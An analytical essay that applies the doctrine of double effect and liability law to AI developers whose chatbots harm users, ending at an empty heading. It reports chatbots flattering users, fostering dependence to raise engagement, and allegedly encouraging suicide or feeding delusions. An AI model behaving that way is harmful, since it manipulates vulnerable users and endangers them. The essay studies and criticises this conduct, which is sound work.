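The doctrine of double effect, which may permit a harm as a foreseen side effect but not as a means, goes back to Thomas Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. He argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

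1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Writers often add a fifth condition, that the person must try to reduce the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that this means accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit.

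The usual illustration of the difference between intended and foreseen harm is a pair of bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing the blast will kill civilians nearby. Many people think only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if both are certain to kill the same number. The tactical bomber would be glad if no civilians were there, but the terror bomber would need another target because his plan depends on killing them.

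The doctrine does not excuse all unintended harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor sincerely regrets the patient's death. Similarly, a developer that foresees a harm and could easily reduce it but does nothing fails the fifth condition, even if it did not intend the harm.

Some critics say that specific duties of this kind make the doctrine of double effect unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the customary rules of war require attackers to take feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians, while the doctrine doesn't mention a duty to warn. A developer's duties to protect distressed users and disclose known risks might likewise hold without the doctrine. But these duties do not explain why so many people still judge two bombers differently when both take the same precautions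 and kill the same number of people.

### Quinn's defence and the problem of closeness

The doctrine of double effect depends on separating what someone intends from what they merely foresee, and a clever defendant can draw that line almost anywhere. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber doesn't need the civilians to be dead, only to seem dead until the war ends. Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth. They might argue that they want only to blow him into small pieces with dynamite, not to kill him. Foot thought this ridiculous, but found it hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone aims at before it counts as part of the aim. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if we define intended means narrowly enough, the doctrine permits anything.

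Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether they are harmed at least partly as a result. If so, he calls it direct agency, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. The terror bomber meets this test because she deliberately bombs civilians to serve her purpose, whether or not she needs them dead. A company that deliberately draws lonely users into opening its companion app every night can't avoid the charge of direct agency by saying it intended the habit but not the dependence.

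Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because, besides the harm, it involves an offensive "presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes". Unlike a tactical bomber, who has no use for the people near the factory, a company that earns more when lonely people stay lonely has a use for their loneliness.

The objection to harming people as a means has to be about the harm and not just about using them. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, notes that one justification of the doctrine would make it wrong even to benefit others as a means. A developer would then be wrong to make a language app teach people well because satisfied learners pay.

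Quinn allows direct agency in some cases, but he holds that harm caused this way needs a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm would need as a side effect. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) build a secular version of the doctrine on his distinction, for cases where some harm is unavoidable and the agent has chosen the least serious one.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, show that Quinn's definition of direct agency is too broad. In one case, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a made-up story about music there, knowing that drunk drivers racing along the route will kill him. Jack needs only Sam's absence and gains nothing from his death, so the death looks like a side effect, though a wicked one. Quinn's definition still counts this as direct agency, because Jack deliberately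 involves Sam in the trip to serve his own purpose and Sam dies as a result. By the same reasoning, selling nearly any harmful product would be direct agency, because companies involve people in using their products in order to make money.

One could require the harm to come from exactly the part of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. This would correct the verdict on Jack, because he benefits from Sam's absence but the drive kills Sam. But it would also acquit the terror bomber, because only the appearance of death serves her purpose. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still needs an account of closeness.

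The usual way to tell whether a harm is a means is to ask whether the plan would suffer if the harm vanished. Developers can use this as a practical test if they consider only changes they could really make. No bomber can arrange for civilians to look dead for years and then recover, so a bomber whose plan needs them to look dead is relying on their deaths. Similarly, a company is relying on a harm if it can't keep its nightly visits without it.

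### Does intention affect what one may do?

Other critics think no improved definition will help. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed in *The Methods of Ethics* that, for exact moral discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence a person foresees as certain or probable because, he argued, we can't escape responsibility for a bad result we foresaw by saying we didn't want it.

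Defenders of the doctrine of double effect can agree with Sidgwick that people are responsible for the harm they foresee, but reject his definition of intention, which includes foreseen consequences. Both bombers are responsible for the deaths they cause, but they have different plans, and the difference predicts what each will do next. If the civilians leave town, only the terror bomber will follow them. Under Sidgwick's definition, we would need another term to describe that difference.

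Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different objection in 1991. A pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson argued that it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on which of the two he intends to hit, since the same bombs would fall on the same buildings. Thomas Scanlon developed a similar view in 2008. He argued that a bad intention shows what is wrong with someone's reasoning but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

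The argument that intent doesn't matter is persuasive for a single release decision. If a board asks whether it may launch a new model, its advisers should look at the likely harms, the benefits and the alternatives. They don't need to examine the directors' motives, because two companies that release identical models to identical users do the same harm, whatever they intended.

However, a company makes many decisions after the launch, such as whether to pay for a safeguard, which complaints to investigate and whether to keep a metric. A company that relies on users' dependence has a reason to make all of these decisions in ways that preserve it. Scanlon can agree that intentions help predict conduct and still hold that the wrong lies in the later conduct. In practice, the two sides are then fairly close, because both would want to know what the company's plan relies on.

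### What people call intentional

Ordinary judgements about intention may also be too biased to support the doctrine. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the programme. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

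| Story | Said the chairman or lieutenant did it intentionally |
|---|---|
| Chairman's programme harms the environment | 82% |
| Chairman's programme helps the environment | 23% |
| Lieutenant's order sends soldiers into the line of fire | 77% |
| Lieutenant's order takes soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% |

The lieutenant, who cared only about capturing a hill, appeared in a second experiment with 42 people. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

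If people call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, it is circular for them to also disapprove of it because it was intentional. The contrast between the two bombers could be partly an illusion caused by this circular reasoning.

Most people apparently mean it when they say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, though one objection is that they say so only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this objection in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by giving people another way to blame him. They asked 67 participants to rank four statements, and 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he did so knowingly but not intentionally, and still deserved blame. In a second study of 250 people, participants rated the statements much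 the same whether they saw one or all four.

A better reply is that the doctrine doesn't rely on the everyday word. The chairman's profits would not fall if the programme stopped harming the environment, so the harm is a side effect under the practical test, whatever anyone thinks of him. He still has no defence, because he didn't try to weigh the harm or reduce it.

Given Knobe's finding, a company that publicly says it didn't intend a harm should expect most people to disbelieve it, particularly if the company seemed not to care. For the same reason, journalists and researchers who are angry about a harm should check whether the company relied on the harm before calling it deliberate.

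### Three developers

The practical test gives different results for three invented companies. In each case the company has decent aims and its product harms some users.

| Company | What it does | If the harm vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor | Releases the tutor knowing that blunt corrections will worsen some students' anxiety | Every metric would stay the same or improve |
| Companion app | Trains on return visits and learns that users' dependence causes much of the gain | Most of the gain would disappear |
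| General chatbot | Releases whichever candidate brings more users back in an A/B test, without asking why | A different candidate might win |

Suppose the tutor has 2 million students and its developer expects it to harm about 200 of them. Those students tend to leave, so the developer gains nothing from their distress. The harm is a side effect, and the developer may be able to justify it if the tutor does enough good. But if a safeguard that recognises distress would prevent 150 of the 200 cases and delay some replies by a second, a developer that refuses to add it fails the condition on reducing harm.

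Fischer and colleagues describe a case that shows how wrong it can be to cause harm purely as a side effect. To save valuable books from a bomb, some people carry the bomb across the library and leave it on the table where Mary is working. They don't need Mary for anything, and could have told her to leave. Fischer and colleagues think this is as hard to justify as sending Mary to fetch the bomb without telling her what it is. Likewise, the tutor company isn't excused much by having no use for its students' anxiety.

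In the companion app example, dependence accounted for 3.2 of the 3.6 extra days of use that soothing replies brought each month. Without dependence, the metric would clearly fall, but whether that would hurt the company's plan depends on why it wants the visits. If the company uses visits as a proxy for how much the app helps people, removing dependence would make the proxy more accurate, and the company should welcome the lower figure. If it wants the visits for the revenue, it would lose most of what it wanted.

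The size of the loss matters too. Suppose the company adopts only changes that add at least one day of use. Without dependence, the soothing replies would add 0.4 days, so the company would have rejected them. If its minimum were 0.3 days, it would have adopted them anyway, so its decision wouldn't have relied on the harm, even though it would still benefit from it.

Now suppose the chatbot company compares two candidates. One raises return visits by 3%, entirely because it is more useful. The other raises them by 5%, with 1 point from usefulness and 4 from dependence. The company releases the second, which would have lost without the harm. But it can't have chosen dependence as a means, because nobody there had thought about it. OpenAI's launch of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was a mixed case, since some staff had noticed a problem that improved the model's A/B test results.

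The chatbot company and the companion company may differ only in what they know. Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* raises this difficulty for the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. If the tactical bomber merely doesn't believe that killing civilians would help win the war, he might have become a terror bomber had he believed it, so it would be strange to give him much credit for his intentions.

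The same question for the chatbot company is what it would do if an analyst explained why the harmful candidate won. If it would drop the candidate, it has made a mistake that better testing could correct. If its rule is to release the winner whatever the reason, it has agreed in advance to use any harm that helps a candidate win, and has chosen not to find out which harm it is using.

Quinn also discusses doctors who leave some patients untreated to learn from the course of their disease. He counts this as direct agency because the doctors make use of the patients' condition. An A/B test resembles this case if the company suspects that a version is harmful and exposes people to it to see how they react, but not if the company has good reason to think both versions are safe.

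### The erosion argument

The companion company might have started training in good faith and discovered the role of dependence later. One argument concludes that this discovery gradually erodes its defence:

1. The developer aims to raise a metric.
2. The optimiser finds behaviour that raises the metric by harming users.
3. The developer learns that the harm is raising the metric.
4. The developer continues to train on the same metric, though it could stop.
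5. Anyone who knowingly continues to rely on a harm to reach an aim is using that harm as a means.
6. The developer is therefore using the harm as a means and can't call it a side effect.

The first premise is often only partly true, since developers usually adopt a metric because they think it tracks something more valuable. The premise becomes more accurate when managers set targets for the metric itself and reward staff for meeting them.

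The second premise needs evidence about causes, because dependence can also be a by-product of whatever raises the metric. The company would have to reduce dependence experimentally and see whether visits fall.

The third premise is about knowledge, which is rarely all or nothing. An analyst may estimate that dependence causes between a tenth and a half of the gain, and the people who choose the metric may never see that estimate. A company shouldn't be able to protect itself by keeping its decision-makers ignorant, but a junior employee's guess isn't the same as a finding the board has read.

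The fourth premise covers very different kinds of conduct. One company might keep using a metric for a month while it builds a replacement. Another might keep a model because an earlier version was worse at medical questions. A third might reject a finished replacement because visits would fall. All three know about the harm when they continue, but only the third continues to keep the visits that the harm brings in.

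The fifth premise is too strong as it stands, and Frances Kamm offers a counterexample. In her doctrine of triple effect, she distinguishes acting in order to produce an effect from acting because the effect will occur. In one of her cases, bombing a factory is worthwhile only because the local people will be too stricken with grief for the civilians killed in the bombing to rebuild it. Kamm argues that the bomber can go ahead because of the grief without aiming at the deaths. Similarly, a company might keep selling a finished app because dependent users make it profitable, without aiming at their dependence.

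The analogy is much weaker for a company that keeps training. Kamm's bomber drops the bombs once and does nothing to make sure that civilians die. The company doesn't have to pursue the harm either, but it has set up a process in which each new round of training on return visits searches for whatever brings users back, including new ways of making people dependent if a safeguard blocks the old ones.

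A sales manager who pays commission might learn that an agent gets orders by frightening elderly customers. If the manager renews the agent's contract on the same terms because sales are good, few people would accept that the customers' fear is a side effect of the manager's plan. The manager could reply that tolerating a method isn't the same as choosing it. This is plausible on the day of the discovery but becomes less so with every renewal, particularly if the manager could base pay on something other than orders.

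The argument therefore succeeds against a developer that knows the harm raises its metric, has a reasonable alternative, and keeps training on the metric for that gain, but not against one that continues for other reasons while trying to remove the harm.

Even where the argument fails, a company that knows about the harm has to reconsider whether the benefit is proportionate, and the benefit may be much smaller than it thought. If the companion company counts all 3.6 extra days as evidence that users like the app, it counts 3.2 days of harm as a benefit. A company that knows about the harm also has no excuse for not looking for alternatives.

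But knowing about the harm doesn't change why the company originally chose the metric. It also doesn't make the harm the tutor causes a means to the company's goal, however certain that harm becomes, because the tutor company's plan doesn't depend on it.

Harming someone as a means to an end can sometimes be justified. A surgeon amputates a limb to save the patient's life, and a dentist may cause pain to find the bad tooth. In both cases the person who bears the harm also gets the benefit and has normally agreed to it. When a companion app makes a user dependent in order to raise revenue, the user neither gets that benefit nor has agreed to the harm.

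### Judging a company by its results

Some people would judge organisations by their results, without asking what they intended. Their slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does", comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He used it in an address in Spain published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). Quality Digest gives a negative version, that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is something it consistently fails to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

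In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that, taken literally, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients and the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. Hospitals try to cure everyone and often fail. The buses exist to carry people, and their emissions are a side effect. He thought people mostly used the maxim to pick a system's worst result and declare it the secret goal.

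Alexander answered the maxim's many defenders in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader defended it as a reply to managers who protect a failing system by restating its good intentions. The reader argued that anyone who continues a system with known outcomes tacitly accepts them as its real purpose. This is a shorter form of the erosion argument and has the same weakness, because the city has long known about its buses' emissions, but they are not the purpose of the buses. Alexander accepts that if a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, we should consider a hidden purpose. But he thinks we should also consider hard trade-offs, competing groups and incompetence.

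His best argument is that we can predict the hospital's behaviour from the aim "cure as many as possible" but not from "cure two-thirds". If someone offered the hospital a cheap way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If its cure rate were heading for 70%, nobody there would accept a plan to bring it back down to 66%.

Alexander's test can distinguish the tutor company from the companion company, which Beer's maxim can't do because both companies harm their users. The tutor company would accept a free remedy for students' anxiety, while a companion company that wanted visits for revenue would refuse a remedy that cost it most of its gain.

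Another reader, Leah Libresco Sargeant, drew almost the same test from the doctrine of double effect. She asked whether a system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. Alexander found this interesting but doubted that we can always say what "the system" would do. For example, a charity's board and donors might gladly stop paying its chief executive if the poor would get just as much help, but the chief executive would not want them to.

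AI companies have safety staff who would give up some growth and product managers who would not. The best evidence of whether a company relies on a harm is what it does when these groups disagree. If it repeatedly rejects remedies because they would reduce usage, it relies on the harm, even if most of its employees wish it didn't.

For some purposes, however, it is enough to judge a system by its results. One of Alexander's readers took the maxim to mean only that a system reliably produces an outcome, as if someone had designed it to. Anyone deciding whether a product needs to change can use that interpretation without knowing what its makers wanted.

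### Building the doctrine into machines

Computer scientists have also tried to program the doctrine into AI systems. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a survey of ethical principles in computing, lists several attempts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord translate the doctrine's conditions into formal logic in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Their software approves an action only if no rule forbids it, its net benefit exceeds a set amount, the system intends a good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect serves as a means to a good one.

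To test whether one effect is a means to another, the software deletes every statement about the things involved in the first effect from its description of the world, then checks whether the second still follows. If someone throws a stone at a window, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so the throw was a means of breaking it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this definition is far from perfect. They also leave out one condition as too difficult to compute, namely that the agent would rather not have to act at all.

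Even a perfect version of the software would check only the system's own choices. It might stop a companion app from using someone's dependence to bring them back the next day, but only if the system's intentions could be inspected, and whether that is possible for trained models is disputed. The software doesn't examine the company's earlier decision to reward return visits.

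## What does the law ask of a developer who could foresee the harm?

A developer can owe compensation for harm it never intended. In many claims, the claimant only has to show that a careful company would have foreseen the harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost, or that the product was defective. Intent can still raise the damages, and some crimes require it. So far, American courts have mostly decided whether claims over chatbots can go ahead, and several European rules are very new or not yet in force.

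### Four degrees of fault

Suppose a team finds before launch that its new assistant endorses 9% of users' false beliefs about health. Retraining it with a penalty on agreement, which the team has already tried, would reduce this to 3% but would cost $300,000 and delay the launch by two weeks. The company launches without the fix, even though the team expects that 40 more people will need hospital treatment before the next update as a result, at an average loss of $50,000 each.

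The four grades that Ashton took from criminal law (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence) have close counterparts in tort law, which governs compensation for injuries. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of that law. Under its first section, people intend a result if they act to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow from their act. Tort law can therefore treat a harm as intended even if it was only a side effect.

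English criminal law has a similar rule. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intent if the man had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords thought this test too lax and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. A jury may find intent from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Lawyers still disagree about whether such foresight is a kind of intent or only evidence of it.

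The Restatement's commentary limits the rule on intentional injury to cases where someone knows that harm is substantially certain to reach a particular victim, or a member of a small group in one area. The rule therefore doesn't cover the company, whose 40 expected patients are unknown people among millions of users. Without this limit, the Restatement would make the company liable for intentional injury, because with 40 expected cases it is practically certain that somebody will get hurt. The same would be true of a railway company, which knows that its trains will injure people over the years, though nobody thinks it intends to injure them.

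Recklessness is a much better description. Under the Restatement, people are reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and taking the precaution would be such a small burden compared with the risk that failing to do so shows indifference. The company knew of the risk and had the precaution ready.

Negligence doesn't require the company to have noticed the risk at all. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a comparison. A failure to take a precaution is negligent if

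burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Here the burden is $300,000 and the expected loss is $2 million. The burden should also include what users lose by waiting. If the update corrected a dangerous fault in the old version, a two-week delay might hurt more people than the fix would save, and launching without the delay could be the careful choice.

### Design defect and failure to warn

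Product liability focuses on what the company sold rather than on its conduct. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has had two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, the claimant must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

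None of these tests requires proof that anyone wanted or even expected the harm. The company in the example would do badly under all of them because it has already built the safer alternative. A company that had never tried a penalty could argue more convincingly that the fix was impractical, though the claimant could point to published methods or a less sycophantic earlier version.

A failure to warn is a separate defect. Most chat assistants carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but users don't learn from it that the assistant is more likely to be wrong when it agrees with them. A more specific warning might not work either, because Cheng and colleagues found that telling people an AI wrote a flattering response did not reduce the response's effect on their judgement. Under the Restatement's rules for products, a warning also does not substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer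 could reasonably have adopted.

Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a man takes leftover antibiotics after the assistant endorses the plan, and has a severe reaction. The fix would have reduced the rate at which the assistant endorses such beliefs from 9% to 3%. If the fixed version errs only where the unfixed one does too, there is a two-in-three chance that it would have corrected him. Civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, so this would be evidence in his favor. If the fix had reduced the rate only to 6%, the chance would be one in three, and he would need other evidence. Either way, he would also have to show that he wouldn't have taken the pills anyway.

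### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

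The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove the provider wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, confirm that the provider need not have intended the harm, but they exclude distortions caused by outside factors that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

The word "purposefully" is open to dispute, because a company could argue that its assistant picked up flattery in training and so nobody used it purposefully. The European Commission takes a broader view in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, under which a system can learn manipulative techniques without its provider planning them. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't contain that word, but loneliness isn't on its list of vulnerabilities. A companion app that makes lonely adults dependent might therefore escape this ban, though an app that does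 the same to children would be much more likely to fall under it.

Article 9 is closer to ordinary safety engineering. Providers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. They must test their systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. A general chat assistant is not normally high-risk, but the homework tutor could be if schools use it to assess what students have learned. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties.

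| Rule | Applies from | Role of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (banned manipulation) | 2 February 2025 | The effect is enough, unless it came from outside factors nobody could reasonably foresee |
| AI Act, Article 9, for listed uses such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | Providers must look for reasonably foreseeable risks |
| AI Act, Article 9, for AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | The same |
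| New Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | A defect is enough, with a narrow defence for undiscoverable ones |

Under the new Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not at fault. A substantial update can count as a new product, so a model released before 9 December 2026 could come under the directive when its developer retrains it. Compensation covers medically recognised harm to mental health.

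Under the directive's main defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. By this standard, a developer could not plead ignorance of sycophancy in a model released in 2027, because researchers have published on it since 2022. The defence could still cover a side effect that no one could have foreseen.

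### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, 2026). Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports their allegations that the risks to teenagers and the public were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the company created a public nuisance. As of 15 October, these allegations had not been established in court (Geo News, 2026).

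OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving them, and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The states reply that the newer version may be no safer.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and Texas followed on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas relies on its law against deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines claims under a similar law with negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. It alleges nearly the same facts for each claim, but what OpenAI allegedly knew varies.

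Florida's consumer law lets the state seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company can therefore face this penalty for overlooking something it should have noticed, even though that isn't willful in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI responded to Florida's suit by listing its safeguards for minors, including a tool that predicts users' ages, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The company also said it had retired GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the incidents, in February 2026.

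### What families and other users allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death, said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and blamed what it called his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product.

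Raine is now one of twelve coordinated cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Four include claims of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as a lack of care. The statute is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, so these negligence claims depend on an intentional crime. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join the group.

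A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe makes a different kind of claim, about one dangerous user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes her allegations. She says GPT-4o fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who was stalking her. In August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged him for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and closed his account. A human reviewer restored it the next day. In November she reported him herself, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing.

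If what she says is accurate, OpenAI's position is very different from that of a company that expects 40 injuries among millions of strangers, because a member of staff had reviewed the account and the person at risk had given her name. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for handing a car to someone they know is drunk. For that claim, at least, she wouldn't need to prove anything about how OpenAI trained the model.

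Victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

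### What courts have decided

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because product liability generally doesn't apply to services. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a boy who died by suicide after talking to a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the design-defect and warning claims. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused his death.

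Lawyers summarise that ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. They differ because the judge's order treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* gives the missing age checks and reporting tools as examples of such defects.

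Sycophancy is hard to place in this distinction because a model flatters people through what it writes, whereas an age check is plainly part of the app. A claimant would have a stronger case arguing that the defect was in the training, for example in a reward that made the model agree more often across millions of conversations on every subject. OpenAI could reply that a tendency to agree is still part of the model's expression. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but she didn't rule out accepting that defence later.

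Social media cases have gone further. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (Mondaq, 2026) explains that the trial judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, did not protect the companies because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the minor regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal. In August it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The amount shows how Meta valued the legal risk, but the settlement isn't a finding that the states were right.

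In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim about addictive design against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury in product liability cases. A user who became dependent on a companion app without suffering bodily harm could lose in New York for the same reason, but might win under the European directive if doctors recognised the dependence as a medical condition.

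OpenAI has lost at least one procedural argument. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit against OpenAI even though his mother's estate was suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling concerned the overlap between the two cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

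### Deliberate design or neglected risk

Plaintiffs often describe the same training decision in incompatible ways. Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals after ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel. In one paragraph of Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he calls his illness both the foreseeable result of a decision to cut safety testing and the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". Florida likewise says OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw users into longer conversations, but also accuses the company of testing too little. The state calls the design reckless at best and wilful at worst.

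American procedure doesn't require a claimant to choose a theory before seeing the defendant's records. The word "deliberate" can mislead, because proof that a company chose a training method isn't proof that it wanted the results. A company may deliberately add thumbs-up clicks to a reward without wanting the model to flatter anyone, and it may want the model to be agreeable without wanting a user to lose touch with reality.

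| How a claimant describes the training | What the claimant needs to prove it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The company made the model agree in order to keep users talking | Messages in which managers wanted more agreement, or rejected a fix because usage would fall | Evidence that the company treated agreement as a fault and trained against it |
| The company knew of the risk and ignored it | Warnings that reached the people who approved the launch, and a fix they could afford | A record of why they thought the risk was small or the fix harmful |
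| The company never checked | Published research from before the launch, and a practical test that it didn't run | Evidence that a reasonable test would have missed the problem |
| The design was defective, whatever the company knew | The model's behaviour, a safer alternative, and proof that the difference caused the injury | Evidence that the safer version would have done more harm elsewhere |

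OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update fits the third row best, since the company had no test for sycophancy. Either side could cite the written rule against sycophancy that OpenAI had published two months earlier, because it is evidence both that the company didn't want a flattering model and that it knew a model could become one.

The Raine family first alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. In October 2025 they alleged instead that OpenAI had twice removed safeguards against suicide to increase engagement. Their lawyers' summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes this as a change from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct and relies on OpenAI's policy documents. Those documents can prove that the rules changed, but they can't easily prove why, or that the new rules altered what the model said to Adam Raine.

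The family accepted this heavier burden partly because a finding of intentional misconduct could raise the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a claimant can succeed without proving that the company meant to hurt anyone. But an officer, director or managing agent must have known of the conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards, so doubts shared only among junior staff may not be enough.

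Most evidence of motives is inside the company, and investigators have started to ask for it. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged. OpenAI responded by describing its protections for minors and people in difficulty, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

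### Is it safer not to write the risk down?

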